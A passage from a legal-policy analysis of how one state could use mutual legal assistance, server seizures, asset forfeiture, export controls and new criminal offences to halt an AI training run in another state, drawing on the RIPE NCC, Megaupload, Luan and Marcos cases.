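According to RIPE NCC, the prosecutor had offered to leave the registry's records in place if it signed an agreement to look after them and follow the police order. The registry regarded this as pressure to accept "voluntarily" an obligation that he couldn't impose. It added that any compulsory freeze would violate European guarantees of property, communication and the freedom to conduct a business, because no sufficiently clear law provided for it. As a less intrusive solution, it suggested that the police run a program to watch the public database for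 changes.

### The ruling

The court heard the case on 29 November 2012 and ruled on 13 February 2013 that RIPE NCC's claims were inadmissible. Dutch law requires a claimant to have a concrete interest in the declaration or prohibition it wants. The prosecutor had neither prosecuted RIPE NCC nor seized anything. By then the order had expired, and the prosecutor's reservation of rights did not amount to a real threat.

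RIPE NCC said the prosecutor had told its lawyers by telephone in November 2011 that he would pursue seizure if the registry did not cooperate. The state replied that he had only mentioned the possibility in an exploratory conversation. The court found that the registry had not presented enough facts to show a real threat. It also refused to assume that every future seizure would be unlawful, since an investigating judge would have to approve one first.

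In the view of Rechtbank Den Haag, RIPE NCC had known about the investigation early, had influenced the wording of the New York order, and had heard in advance that the police would use Article 2, so it was not taken by surprise. It had at least given the impression that it would cooperate fully. The court described the registry's compliance until January as voluntary, which fits the view that the order was not binding, but it did not decide whether the order was binding.

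RIPE NCC did not appeal. In *Handling Requests for Information, Orders and Investigations from Law Enforcement*, its managing director, Pawlik (2013), told members that an appeal was unlikely to bring a clear result and that the registry would in future carry out only legally binding orders. The Dutch law professor Nico van Eijk told the Internet Governance Project that a decision on the substance would have to wait for another case.

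The Netherlands has since gained a power closer to what the Americans needed. Since 2019, a prosecutor with a judge's permission has been able to order a provider of communication services, including a firm that stores data for its users, to make particular data inaccessible to end an offence or prevent new ones. If an AI company kept its model with such a firm and the model was being used for hacking, a prosecutor could perhaps use this power to block access to the weights. The power would be much harder to apply to a company training a model on its own machines, and it requires suspicion of a fairly serious crime under Dutch law.

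### From a registry to a training run

The DNSChanger case shows that a state can act on a foreign request within days and get a result before anyone has settled whether the order is lawful. The organisation that received the Dutch order complied for nine weeks, which could be long enough to interrupt an important part of a training run. But it sympathised with the Dutch authorities' aims, and they did not try to enforce the order when it stopped complying.

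The requests would also differ in what they ask for:

| | DNSChanger | An AI stop order |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | A neutral registry | The company accused of the offence |
| What it must do | Leave four registrations unchanged | End an activity that is under way |
| Effect on its work | None technically, by its own account | Idle machines and a delayed product |
| Source of the foreign order | A court in a criminal case | An agency, perhaps with a criminal case afterwards |

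Almost every difference from the RIPE NCC case makes A's position harder. RIPE NCC's main worry was that its members would lose trust in it over time, yet it still took the state to court. A company losing money every day on an idle cluster would have a much stronger reason to sue, and probably better lawyers. It could also more easily show a concrete interest if B were actually forcing it to stop.

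A might therefore do better to approach someone in the registry's position. If the company rents its cluster, B's police could ask the owner of the data centre to suspend the service. The owner has no stake in the model and may not want a dispute with the police. But it could face a claim for damages under its contract with the company if it suspends the service because of a request it had no duty to obey. A contract that allows suspension at the request of the authorities would reduce that risk.

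B may also have emergency powers outside criminal procedure. For example, German police laws contain general clauses that allow officers to take necessary measures against a concrete danger to public safety, which is a firmer basis than the Dutch Article 2. B could consider using such a power if the AI system was already attacking hospitals or power networks, but the risk from an unfinished model would rarely be concrete enough. B would be acting to protect its own public, based on its own assessment of the danger, so A's role would be to supply convincing evidence quickly. Under the Second Additional Protocol, A's authorities may send information from their own investigation without a request from B if they think it could help B start an investigation.

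## Seizing computers and freezing money instead

If nobody in State B has the power to order the company to stop, B's police may still be able to end the training run by unplugging the company's computers or taking them away. State A could ask B to seize the machines as evidence of a crime, or to hold them until a court confiscates them as property used in the crime. The table compares the two requests if State B is the United States.

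| | Seizure as evidence | Restraint pending confiscation |
|---|---|---|
| What A must show | Probable cause that somebody committed a crime and that the machines contain evidence of it | Good grounds to expect that A's courts will confiscate the machines, for conduct that would also allow forfeiture under US federal law |
| Who decides | A federal judge, if the Justice Department applies | A federal judge, if the Justice Department applies |
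| How long it lasts | No fixed limit, but the owner can ask a judge to return the machines | 14 days, 90 days or the whole of A's case, depending on the owner's chance to object |

### Taking the cluster as evidence

The 2009 American statute on foreign requests allows a search warrant only if the conduct, had it taken place in the United States, would carry more than a year in prison under federal law or the law of even one state. Police can take a computer from a data centre whose operator knew nothing about the crime, just as they can take a camera recording from a shop next to a robbery.

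Police may generally keep evidence as long as the investigation or trial needs it, but a judge who hears the owner's objection will want to know why a copy would not be enough. For most computer evidence a copy is just as good, so investigators often copy the disks and leave or return the machines, but copying a disk does not stop a training run.

The chips that do the training also make poor evidence, because their working memory empties when the power goes off. The logs, the code and the saved copies of the model are on storage machines. A's prosecutors could easily justify a warrant for those machines, but they would struggle to explain what thousands of blank chips would prove. Removing the storage would probably halt the run, because the company could no longer load data or save its progress. But if it had copies of the files elsewhere, it could connect new storage and restart within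 days.

### Holding the cluster for confiscation

Confiscation suits A's purpose better because it is meant to take property away permanently. While the case is pending, a court can issue a restraint order, which forbids anyone to move or dispose of the property. Such an order would stop the company from selling its chips or shipping them abroad, but not necessarily from using them.

A therefore needs B to take the cluster into custody. In domestic American cases, a court may appoint a custodian or take other steps to seize and preserve property subject to forfeiture. The law on foreign cases, section 2467 of title 28 of the US Code, mentions only a "restraining order" to preserve the "availability" of the property. The company could argue that chips remain just as available for confiscation while they are running. A could reply that heavy use wears chips out, but that is a weak reason to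 switch off a whole cluster.

### Section 2467 step by step

American courts traditionally refuse to enforce foreign penalties. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Another Federal Statute Relating to Foreign Judgments* (2025) describes section 2467, which Congress enacted in 2000, as a way around this rule for governments that can get the Attorney General's help. In 2014, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, overturned a ruling that had given Brazil $6.8 million based on a Brazilian criminal forfeiture. The court recognised that Brazil could use section 2467 instead.

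Nearly every country qualifies. Under the text in the United States Code's *Fines, Penalties and Forfeitures* (2018), the requesting state needs either an agreement with the United States on forfeiture or membership of the 1988 UN convention on drug trafficking. The case itself need not involve drugs, so even some countries with no mutual legal assistance treaty with the United States can apply. The procedure for a final confiscation judgment is as follows:

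1. A sends the Attorney General a summary of the case, a certified copy of the judgment, and a sworn statement that the judgment is final and that A gave everyone with an interest in the property time to defend it.
2. The Attorney General, or a delegate, decides whether enforcing the judgment is "in the interest of justice". No court can review this decision.
3. The Justice Department applies to a federal court on A's behalf.
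4. Anyone affected may object that A's courts lacked due process, that they had no jurisdiction over the defendant or the subject matter, that A gave inadequate notice, or that somebody obtained the judgment by fraud.
5. If every objection fails, the court enforces the judgment as if an American court had issued it, and accepts the facts that A's court found.

The second step, certification, gives the US government a veto. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Asset Forfeiture Policy Manual 2025*, the head of the department's asset recovery section can certify any foreign restraining order, but the head of the Criminal Division decides whether to certify a confiscation judgment for more than $5 million. If the government wanted to protect an AI company, it could decline either request without defending its reasons in court.

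If the government certifies the judgment, the company would probably object that A had no authority over machines in the United States. This objection may fail if A's own law clearly gives its courts jurisdiction. *Duran v. United States*, in the Harvard Undergraduate Law Review, describes a case in which victims of the former Philippine president Ferdinand Marcos challenged a Philippine court's jurisdiction over his New York account. The appeals court held that Philippine law governed the question.

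The Marcos case also shows how slow the full procedure can be. The Philippines asked for enforcement in January 2015, and the Second Circuit ruled in its favour in August 2025 (*In re*, 2025). By then the account had grown from $2 million to over $40 million. A cluster would have lost most of its value over the same period, as newer chips superseded its own.

### Restraint before a judgment

Section 2467 also lets a court freeze property in the meantime. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington decided that a court could do this only after a foreign court had ordered forfeiture, by which time the property might be gone. Congress changed the rule later that year with the *Preserving Foreign Criminal Assets for Forfeiture Act of 2010*. The government may now apply for a freeze even before the foreign state has begun forfeiture proceedings.

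The same appeals court explained how long such orders can last in *Gang Luan v. United States of America* (Garland, 2013), a case about a Hong Kong businessman. A judge can issue an order for up to 14 days without telling the owner if there is probable cause and a warning would put the property at risk. A 90-day order, which the judge can extend for good cause, requires a hearing. The judge must find a substantial probability that the foreign state will win, that the property would otherwise disappear, and that the need to preserve it outweighs the hardship to the owner. An order for the whole of the foreign case requires proceedings there that protect the owner about as well as an American forfeiture complaint would.

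Luan's companies had allegedly made more than $186 million from smuggling and related crimes. A Hong Kong court restrained his assets on 15 March 2011, and an American court restrained up to $23.7 million of them on 19 April. Luan objected that Hong Kong had never filed a civil forfeiture complaint. The appeals court upheld the American order because Hong Kong had obtained an arrest warrant and a restraining order, and its court had later held a hearing at which Luan could have appeared. The appeals court did not decide whether fewer steps would have been enough.

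A regulator's stop order on its own would give the company none of these protections. A would need at least a criminal or forfeiture case in its own courts, and preferably a court order naming the cluster. The hardship test would also be harder for A to meet than it was for Hong Kong. Frozen money loses little value, but idling 10,000 chips that rent for $2 an hour each would cost $480,000 a day. The company might never recover that loss. When the government loses a civil forfeiture case under federal law, it must return the property and pay reasonable legal fees, but it generally doesn't have to compensate the owner for lost business.

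### Whether a stop order passes the American test

Section 2467 has its own dual criminality test. The foreign offence must be one for which federal law would allow forfeiture if it were committed in the United States. It isn't enough for the conduct to be a US crime, because many federal crimes carry no forfeiture. The test may be looser in another way, since it covers a "violation" as well as an "offense", so conduct that leads only to civil forfeiture in the United States could pass.

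Defying a foreign AI stop order would not currently give American courts grounds to hold a company's computing clusters. No general federal law makes it a crime to ignore an AI regulator, and the AI Kill Switch Act would add only civil penalties and court orders. A civil penalty takes money from the company as punishment, whereas forfeiture takes property because of its connection to the offence. Congress would need to provide for forfeiture by statute before American courts could hold clusters for foreign regulators.

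A false certificate of compliance would not help A much either. It might support a request for evidence, but federal law doesn't generally provide for forfeiture over false statements to an agency. A would do better if it could prosecute the company for defrauding customers or investors, since federal law allows forfeiture of the proceeds of fraud. Those proceeds would usually be money rather than the cluster.

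Hacking is the most promising offence on which to base a seizure. Federal law allows forfeiture of equipment used to break into other computers, so A might be able to seize a cluster from which an AI system had attacked somebody else's network. A would still have to prove the company's intent, and it could not seize computers over a training run that had harmed nobody.

The section also accepts certain foreign offences listed in the money-laundering statute, including smuggling and export-control violations involving goods that the United States itself controls, such as advanced AI chips. If the company had smuggled its chips out of A, A could ask for the chips themselves. This might stop the run, but the case would be about how the chips reached the data centre, not what the company was training on them.

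### The European alternative

Among EU members, Regulation 2018/1805 gives governments less discretion. It covers freezing and confiscation orders in criminal proceedings and has applied since December 2020 in every member state except Denmark and Ireland. A judge or prosecutor in A sends a standard certificate, and B must carry out the order unless one of a few listed exceptions applies. Those exceptions don't include national security or other essential interests. If A explains that the property is about to disappear, B has 48 hours to decide and another 48 to act. The freeze normally lasts until A's case ends or A lifts it.

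The rules on dual criminality are much like those of the European Investigation Order, so the company could raise the same objections as it would to a search. B doesn't also require that its own law allow confiscation for the crime, as an American court would. The company could also point out that the regulation defines freezing as preventing the destruction, transformation, removal, transfer or disposal of property, and that running a computer isn't obviously any of these.

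### The Megaupload seizures

The best-known international seizure of working servers began on 19 January 2012, when the United States shut down Megaupload, a file-storage service based in Hong Kong. American prosecutors accused its founder, Kim Dotcom, and his colleagues of large-scale copyright infringement and money laundering. Police arrested Dotcom and other executives in New Zealand, and investigators executed search warrants in nine countries, according to HuffPost Canada.

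Most of the machines belonged to hosting companies that had rented them to Megaupload. In the United States, investigators took control of more than 1,100 servers. They copied the data they wanted from the machines of one company, Carpathia, then returned the machines. Carpathia complained that this had cost it money (l33tdawg, 2013, *US rebuffed in effort to get copies of Canadian Megaupload servers*). In the Netherlands, the hosting company LeaseWeb kept 630 servers out of use for about a year at its own expense, then wiped them for new customers. Ordinary users lost files too. One of them, an Ohio man who filmed high-school sports for a living, asked an American court to return his videos.

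The Canadian part of the case most resembles State A's request. In December 2011 the US Justice Department asked Canada to seize 32 servers that Megaupload leased in an Equinix data centre in Toronto. An Ontario judge issued the warrant on 18 January 2012, the day before the shutdown, according to TorrentFreak's *FBI Cannot Examine Megaupload Servers, Canada Appeal Court Rules*. A friendly country can evidently seize computers within about a month of a request if prosecutors prepare the case in advance.

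Canada's mutual legal assistance statute requires a second court order before the authorities can send seized material abroad. The government asked to send the United States a complete copy of all 32 servers. Megaupload didn't contest the seizure, but argued that the servers held as much data as 100 laptops and that little evidence connected them to the alleged crimes (quoted in Geist 2013). The Americans relied on an internal email that described the servers as "database / number crunching machines".

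In January 2013, Justice Pardu adjourned the American request so that the lawyers could agree on a way to separate the relevant data, as the summary in Law Times' *Likely that volume and breadth of relevant data was enormous* makes clear. News reports wrongly said that the court had rejected it. Justice Pardu accepted that much of the material was probably relevant, including financial and traffic records, but she would not release everything without some analysis of what was there. Slaw's *Access to Server Data for Foreign Criminal Investigative Purposes* explains that she drew on an earlier Ontario ruling that permission to search a computer doesn't give police unlimited access to its contents.

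The lawyers couldn't agree on who should do the sorting. In December 2015 another judge, Justice Quigley, allowed American investigators to examine the servers in Canada, provided he saw their report before the government asked again to send anything abroad (First Reference). The investigators would come from an FBI "clean team" that had not worked on the case. Megaupload and Equinix objected, and Megaupload appealed.

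On 31 March 2017 the Ontario Court of Appeal overturned that decision in *United States v. Equinix Inc*. The court was concerned that the report would strongly influence the judge and that it would look unfair for one side's investigators to write it, though it didn't assume that the FBI would break the rules. It said judges should first look for someone independent, and choose an investigator linked to one side only if the independent option would be prohibitively expensive. By then, the Canadian police had held the servers for more than five years.

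This was a poor result for prosecutors who wanted evidence, but it would suit State A very well, because A mainly wants the computers off and they would stay in police storage while the argument about the data went on. But Megaupload had little reason to fight for 32 rented servers after its whole business had closed. An AI company would probably ask for its cluster back on the first day and offer the police a full copy of the storage. The Canadian courts' concern for proportionality would then help the company, since a copy would satisfy most of A's need for evidence.

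New Zealand's courts also considered how broad a computer search may be. The High Court held in 2012 that the warrants for Dotcom's property were too general to be valid, but the Supreme Court upheld them in 2014 despite their defects. A's prosecutors could reduce the risk of such a dispute by naming the machines they want and explaining what each group would prove.

### Other customers and saved copies

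If the company rents its cluster from a cloud provider, B's court has to consider people who aren't accused of anything. The provider owns the chips, and other customers may be using the same building, network and storage. A judge might let police isolate the company's machines but would be reluctant to let them cut off another customer's data, such as a hospital's records. If the company has a whole building to itself, this objection mostly disappears.

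The provider's defence depends on which country's law decides the confiscation. In an ordinary American civil forfeiture case, an owner can keep the property if it didn't know about the illegal use, or if it did what could reasonably be expected of it to end that use once it found out. A provider that learns of the illegal use from a prosecutors' letter could therefore have a strong reason to suspend the company's account. Section 2467 contains no separate defence for innocent owners, so a provider facing a foreign judgment would have to argue its case under A's law in A's courts.

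Suspending the company's account may suit everyone else involved. B avoids the cost of guarding and cooling thousands of machines, and the provider's other customers can keep working. A gets the interruption it wanted, but the provider can restore the account as soon as the pressure ends.

Even a complete seizure may only delay the training. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training so they can recover from hardware failures, and each copy (a checkpoint) contains nearly everything they need to continue. A checkpoint for a model with a trillion parameters might be 14 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer to another country in about three hours.

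To prevent this, A would need to find the copies and ask every country where one is stored to act at the same time, as the United States did with Megaupload. Police would have to remove or lock the company's own copies, because duplicating them as evidence would leave the company still able to use them. If one copy survives, the company's main problem is finding another large cluster. That could take months if suitable chips are scarce, or a few hours if the company already has a second data centre.

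### What freezing the money adds

A could ask B to freeze the company's bank accounts as well as, or instead of, seizing its machines. Under section 2467, the money must be the proceeds of a qualifying offence or correspond to their value. An unfinished model usually earns nothing, so there may be no proceeds to freeze during the training run. A could argue that money from investors counts if the company raised it by promising the forbidden model, but this is uncertain. A could not use the section to collect a fine for defying the order, because a fine isn't the proceeds of an offence.

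Once the company sells access to the model, the revenue is much easier to freeze. Prosecutors might also argue that money set aside for electricity and rent is an instrumentality of the crime. But courts usually leave a company enough money for wages and other necessary costs, and they may let it pay the data centre's bills too. A company that has paid for its computing in advance could also finish the training run before the freeze had any effect.

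A can freeze accounts at home without B's help, and regulators can sometimes obtain freezes abroad without a criminal case. If money subject to forfeiture under American law is in a foreign bank, US prosecutors can also seize the same amount from the account that the bank keeps with an American bank. The Justice Department's manual reserves this for extraordinary cases, such as when the foreign country doesn't recognise the American offence. The foreign bank bears the immediate loss, so its government is likely to object.

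Freezing money may be most useful after B has seized the cluster. Dotcom launched a new storage service, Mega, a year after the Megaupload raids. An AI company with a saved checkpoint could try to restart in another country, but it would need to rent many chips, and few providers would reserve them for a customer whose accounts were frozen.

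## Making defiance of a stop order a crime

State A's legislature can remove some of the obstacles to its request by making it a crime to defy the stop order. Existing laws and bills offer four ways to do so. A statute can make it an offence to breach the order. An agency can issue the order under export or sanctions law, where violations already carry prison sentences. A statute can ban the activity itself, so that no order is necessary. Or a court can confirm the order and punish disobedience as contempt.

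### Punishing breach of the order

Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 contains perhaps the closest working equivalent of an AI stop order. An inspector who believes an activity involves a risk of serious personal injury may serve a prohibition notice, which can take effect at once. The employer has 21 days to appeal to a tribunal, but the work stays stopped in the meantime unless the tribunal decides otherwise. Breaching the notice carries up to two years in prison, even if nobody was hurt. Directors can also be guilty if they agreed to the breach or let it happen through neglect.

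American mine inspectors have a similar power to order people out of a dangerous mine, and an operator who wilfully ignores the order faces up to a year in prison. If the United States were State B, that maximum would be slightly too low for a court to issue a search warrant on a foreign request. State B may therefore have the right kind of offence but punish it too lightly to allow a search.

Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block or undo acquisitions that threaten national security. In November 2022, they ordered the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia to sell at least 86% of a semiconductor factory in Wales. Disobeying such an order without reasonable excuse carries up to five years in prison. An order can also govern the conduct abroad of British nationals, residents and companies, and of anyone else who does business in Britain. The Act covers only acquisitions,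 so ministers couldn't use it to stop an ordinary training run, but a legislature could copy its rule on conduct abroad for AI stop orders.

China's version applies to companies that provide online services. Under Article 286-1 of the Criminal Law, in force since November 2015, a provider commits an offence if it neglects its legal duties to keep its network secure, refuses to correct the problem after a regulator orders it to, and thereby causes serious consequences, such as a major leak of users' data. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. In guidance issued in 2019, China's highest court and prosecution office told judges to consider whether the order had a legal basis, whether its demands and deadline were clear and reasonable, and whether the provider was able to comply. These conditions would be sensible for an AI offence too, but requiring serious consequences would be a mistake,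 because the offence would then not cover defiance of an order to stop a training run that has harmed nobody.

### Orders under export law

The June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models show how a government can issue a stop order with criminal penalties under a law that never mentions stop orders. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which the company received on 12 June, required it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, including its own foreign employees in the United States. On 26 June Lutnick exempted those employees and certain "trusted partners" for Mythos 5 only. He withdrew the whole requirement on 30 June, after what Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) called an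 18-day standoff.

The Commerce Department often uses such "is-informed" letters to tell a company privately that a particular export needs a licence. It has sent them, for example, to American firms selling chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) found that the method was not new, but it found no precedent for an order covering every foreign national worldwide.

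The order's legality is doubtful. Lutnick relied on a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies and on a rule about exports that might reach foreign military intelligence services. Mayer Brown pointed out that the department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The department had also said in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. A bill to give the department power over remote access was still before Congress. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to have the order set aside.

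Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied on the day it received the letter. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding and objected that the government had given only verbal evidence of a narrow way around the model's safeguards. Had the company defied the order, its managers would have risked prison. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 4819. Penalties*, anyone who wilfully violates an export-control order faces a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. The civil penalty of $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction for each violation is much smaller than the one in the AI Kill Switch Act. American sanctions law, as published on OpenJurist, also makes it unlawful to violate an order, with up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations.

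The same section of the U.S. Code also covers people who help. It forbids anyone to finance, service or use an item subject to the export rules while knowing that a violation involving it has occurred or is about to occur. If the cluster in State B contained American chips, a foreign data centre that kept them running for a forbidden purpose might commit a crime under U.S. law. This could make suppliers and landlords nervous even if B's government refused to cooperate.

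However, export law controls the movement of goods and technology, not training itself. To halt training, the agency would have to tie its order to an export, a controlled chip or a regulated service. The offence may also have no counterpart in B. Most industrial countries punish breaches of their own export controls, but few list AI models as controlled items.

Prosecutors have a way around this, as the case of Meng Wanzhou shows. Canada arrested Meng, the finance chief of the Chinese company Huawei, in December 2018 at the request of the United States, which accused her of misleading a bank about business in Iran. Canada no longer had matching sanctions on Iran, so she argued that what she was really accused of was not a crime there. In May 2020 a judge in British Columbia rejected the argument because lying to a bank is fraud in Canada. The judge treated the American sanctions as background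 that explained why the lie put the bank at risk. A's prosecutors could similarly rely on lies that the company told its bank or investors about a stop order. But this charge, like one of lying to the agency, would not work against a company that had been honest.

### Banning the activity

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would permanently prohibit systems that outperform people in most cognitive tasks, and systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause work on advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) puts the threshold for the pause at 10^25 training operations, which is less than outside researchers estimate OpenAI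 used for GPT-4, released in 2023.

Under *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. Sanders and Casar compared this with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors called the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving a company or taking away its legal right to operate.

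A ban like this would solve A's timing problem. The crime begins with the activity, so A's prosecutors could send their request on the first day of a forbidden training run, without waiting for an agency to issue an order and the company to ignore it. Investigators could also check a computing threshold fairly easily from outside the company. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, reaches 10^25 operations in about 29 days. Delivery records and electricity bills could therefore give a judge good reason to suspect a crime before anyone had seen the company's files.

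The bill would also ban any system that shows even one of six "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive people, to modify its own functions, or to automate AI research. This test is much harder to apply, because proving such a trait normally requires access to the model, which is what A would be asking B to provide. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the bill defines a precursor as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence. It also quotes the sponsors' announcement, in which they described today's models as already able to hack into computers and automate research. If that description is accurate, the leading companies would be committing a serious crime as soon as the bill took effect.

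B's court would not have to transpose an order from A, so the uncertainty over *Grundza* would disappear. But B would need a similar ban, and in the example it permits the training. The bill tries to deal with this by requiring the new department to work with the State Department towards international agreements against superintelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Such an agreement could follow the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires each party to make the banned activities a crime, apply that law to its own nationals wherever they are, and give other parties appropriate legal assistance. If A and B had both joined a treaty like that, dual criminality would rarely be a problem.

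When the sponsors introduced the bill, Cappelletti (2026) wrote in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Casar has since proposed a "skinny" bill for the new Congress. It would cover only AI that designs and builds better AI, and he thinks it could win some Republican votes.

### Contempt of court

A government can also obtain criminal penalties without creating a new offence. For instance, if a company disobeyed an injunction that the Attorney General had obtained under the AI Kill Switch Act, the judge could punish the company for contempt. American law already works this way for export investigations. Ignoring a Commerce Department subpoena is not contempt, but the department can get a court order to enforce the subpoena, and a court can punish a company that disobeys that order.

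Whether a mutual legal assistance treaty covers the case depends on the kind of contempt. In the United States, civil contempt pressures someone to obey, for instance through a daily fine that ends when they comply. Criminal contempt punishes past disobedience and involves a prosecutor, proof beyond a reasonable doubt and, for serious penalties, a jury. In 1968 the Supreme Court called criminal contempt a crime in the ordinary sense. In 1994 it held that $52 million in fines on a miners' union for repeatedly breaking an injunction were criminal, even though the trial judge had announced the amounts in advance and called them civil. An American request about criminal contempt should therefore count as a criminal matter, but one about civil contempt probably would not.

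England treats disobedience of an injunction as civil contempt, even though a judge can imprison the offender for up to two years. The UK Supreme Court confirmed this in 2014 in the case of O'Brien, whom the United States had extradited to Britain to face fraud charges. Extradition law generally barred Britain from trying him for earlier offences outside the request. But a court could still jail him for breaching an order that froze his assets, because this contempt was not a criminal offence. For the same reason, Britain would find it hard to describe such a contempt as a criminal matter when requesting evidence from abroad.

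Dual criminality is another difficulty. If the cluster were in Germany, A would have trouble finding a German offence that matched its own. German courts can fine or detain somebody who breaks an injunction, but they do so to enforce a civil judgment, not to punish a crime.

A contempt charge does have an advantage over a charge of breaching an agency's order. In the US, a person who disobeys an injunction usually can't argue in defense that the judge was wrong to issue it, because they were supposed to obey it and appeal. The Supreme Court applied this rule in 1967 to civil rights marchers in Birmingham, Alabama. A company charged with breaching an agency's order often has more room to argue that the order was invalid. A judge's approval might also make B's authorities more willing to believe that A had a serious reason to act. However, A would first have to win a civil case and then prove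 disobedience, which would take time while the machines were running.

### What a four-year maximum can open

Two United Nations conventions provide for legal assistance over "serious crime", which both define as an offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison. Breach of a British prohibition notice carries a lower maximum, as does the Chinese offence. The offences in the British investment law, American export law and the Sanders–Casar bill all qualify. Criminal contempt arguably qualifies too, because US federal law sets no maximum sentence for it, although American appeals courts disagree about how to classify it.

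The UN Convention against Transnational Organized Crime has been in force since 2003 and has more than 190 parties. Two further conditions apply:

- The offence must be transnational. It is enough that a substantial part of the planning or control took place in one state and the act in another, which fits a company whose directors in A keep a cluster running in B.
- It must involve an organised criminal group, meaning at least three people who act together over a period of time to commit a serious crime for financial or other material benefit.

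The negotiators wrote the second condition with the mafia and traffickers in mind, but its literal definition comes close to covering a board that agrees to defy a stop order so that it can sell a more capable model. The company would argue that its aim is to build a model and that any offence is incidental. A court could reasonably accept either argument. A university laboratory that trained a model out of scientific curiosity would fall outside the definition because it was not seeking a material benefit.

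If the convention applies, it can serve as a mutual legal assistance treaty between countries that have none. The United States has no general treaty of that kind in force with Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Norway or Singapore, but all five are parties to the convention. It provides for the usual forms of help, such as documents, searches and freezing orders. B may still refuse if the conduct is not a crime there, or if helping would harm its essential interests.

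The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, would be easier to use for electronic evidence. Countries can use it to request electronic evidence of any serious crime, whether or not an organised group is involved, so a suitable offence of defying a stop order would qualify even though the company has not hacked anyone. A could ask for server logs and other data, but B could again insist on dual criminality.

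More than 70 countries signed the convention after it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. The United States did not sign there. The convention creates no duty to help yet, because it needs 40 ratifications to enter into force and has far fewer. Human rights groups oppose it partly because of the four-year threshold, which a government can meet by setting long sentences for criticising officials or for peaceful protest.

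A may already have a simpler way to get electronic evidence. The Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime has about 80 parties, including the United States, Britain and Japan, and lets them request electronic evidence of any crime, whatever the maximum sentence. The main gap is that China, India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have not joined.

### State A's request with and without a crime

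The table applies the tests to the original example, in which A wants to halt a training run in B. The middle column assumes that A punishes defiance of a stop order with at least four years in prison. The last column assumes that B also punishes defiance of its own agency's AI stop orders, with a similar sentence.

| Test | Civil penalties only | A crime in A only | A crime in both |
|---|---|---|---|
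| Is it a criminal matter? | Usually no; some European rules cover it if the right court hears appeals | Yes, once the company has defied the order | Yes, once the company has defied the order |
| Can A's agency use a clause like Article 8? | No | Yes, if it has a specific power to refer cases and contemplates doing so | Yes, on the same condition |
| Can A get records and voluntary interviews? | Usually not under a treaty | Often, because many treaties don't require dual criminality for them | Yes, unless B has another ground for refusal |
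| Can A get a search? | Usually not | Probably not, where B insists on dual criminality | Yes, if B's offence covers comparable facts and its search rules allow it |
| Can B refuse to protect essential interests? | It rarely needs to | Yes | Yes |
| Can B's prosecutors order the company to stop? | No | Rarely | Rarely, but B's agency could issue its own order |
| Can B hold the machines for confiscation? | No | Probably not | Only if the laws of both states allow confiscation for this offence |
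| Do the UN conventions help? | No | Perhaps, but B may refuse for lack of dual criminality | Perhaps, if their other conditions are met |

A crime in A alone therefore mainly opens up ordinary evidence, such as billing records and a manager's voluntary statement.

If B passes a matching law, A may no longer need legal assistance to stop the run. A's agency could send its evidence to B's agency and ask it to issue its own order, which would bind the company directly. The criminal request would then be useful mainly for convicting the people who defied A's order.

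### What an offence cannot do

Prosecutors would still have to wait for the company to defy the order, unless they had evidence of another crime, such as an agreement among the directors to ignore the order when it came. An agency can shorten the wait by setting a deadline of hours, but the company must have a realistic chance to comply. It can stop a cluster quickly, but proving that no copy of the model is running elsewhere takes longer.

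Human rights treaties and the US Constitution also forbid applying the offence to conduct that took place before the law existed. If the legislature created the offence in July, a company that began training in May could not be guilty for what it did in May, but it could be guilty if it kept training in August after receiving an order. If lawmakers banned training itself, they would have to decide what companies should do with runs already under way and models already in use.

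Prosecutors must usually prove more than the fact that the machines kept running. British health and safety law is unusually strict, but American export offences require wilful conduct, which generally means that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. A clear order delivered to the chief executive is strong evidence of that knowledge. But the company may produce a legal opinion that the order was invalid, and the doubts about the Anthropic letter suggest that such an opinion would sometimes be sincere. It is even harder to prove that a particular manager is guilty if several people in two countries shared control of the cluster.

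A's statute must also cover conduct in B. American courts presume that federal laws apply only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. In *United States v. Bowman* (1922), the Supreme Court relaxed this presumption for some crimes against the government itself, such as defrauding it from abroad, and prosecutors could argue that defying a federal agency is one of these crimes. The legislature should not rely on that argument. It could instead punish directors who fail to give the instructions needed to carry out an order, wherever the machines are. The offence would then take place at the headquarters.

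Even if A's criminal court ordered the company to stop as part of a sentence, B would have no general duty to enforce that order. A could ask B to extradite the directors, but many countries do not extradite their own nationals, and most require the conduct to be a crime in both countries. A could also have the directors arrested if they travelled to A or to a friendlier country. The threat of arrest could give them a strong reason to comply, but only if they travel or have a home, family or property that A can reach.

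### Whether prison sentences are worth it

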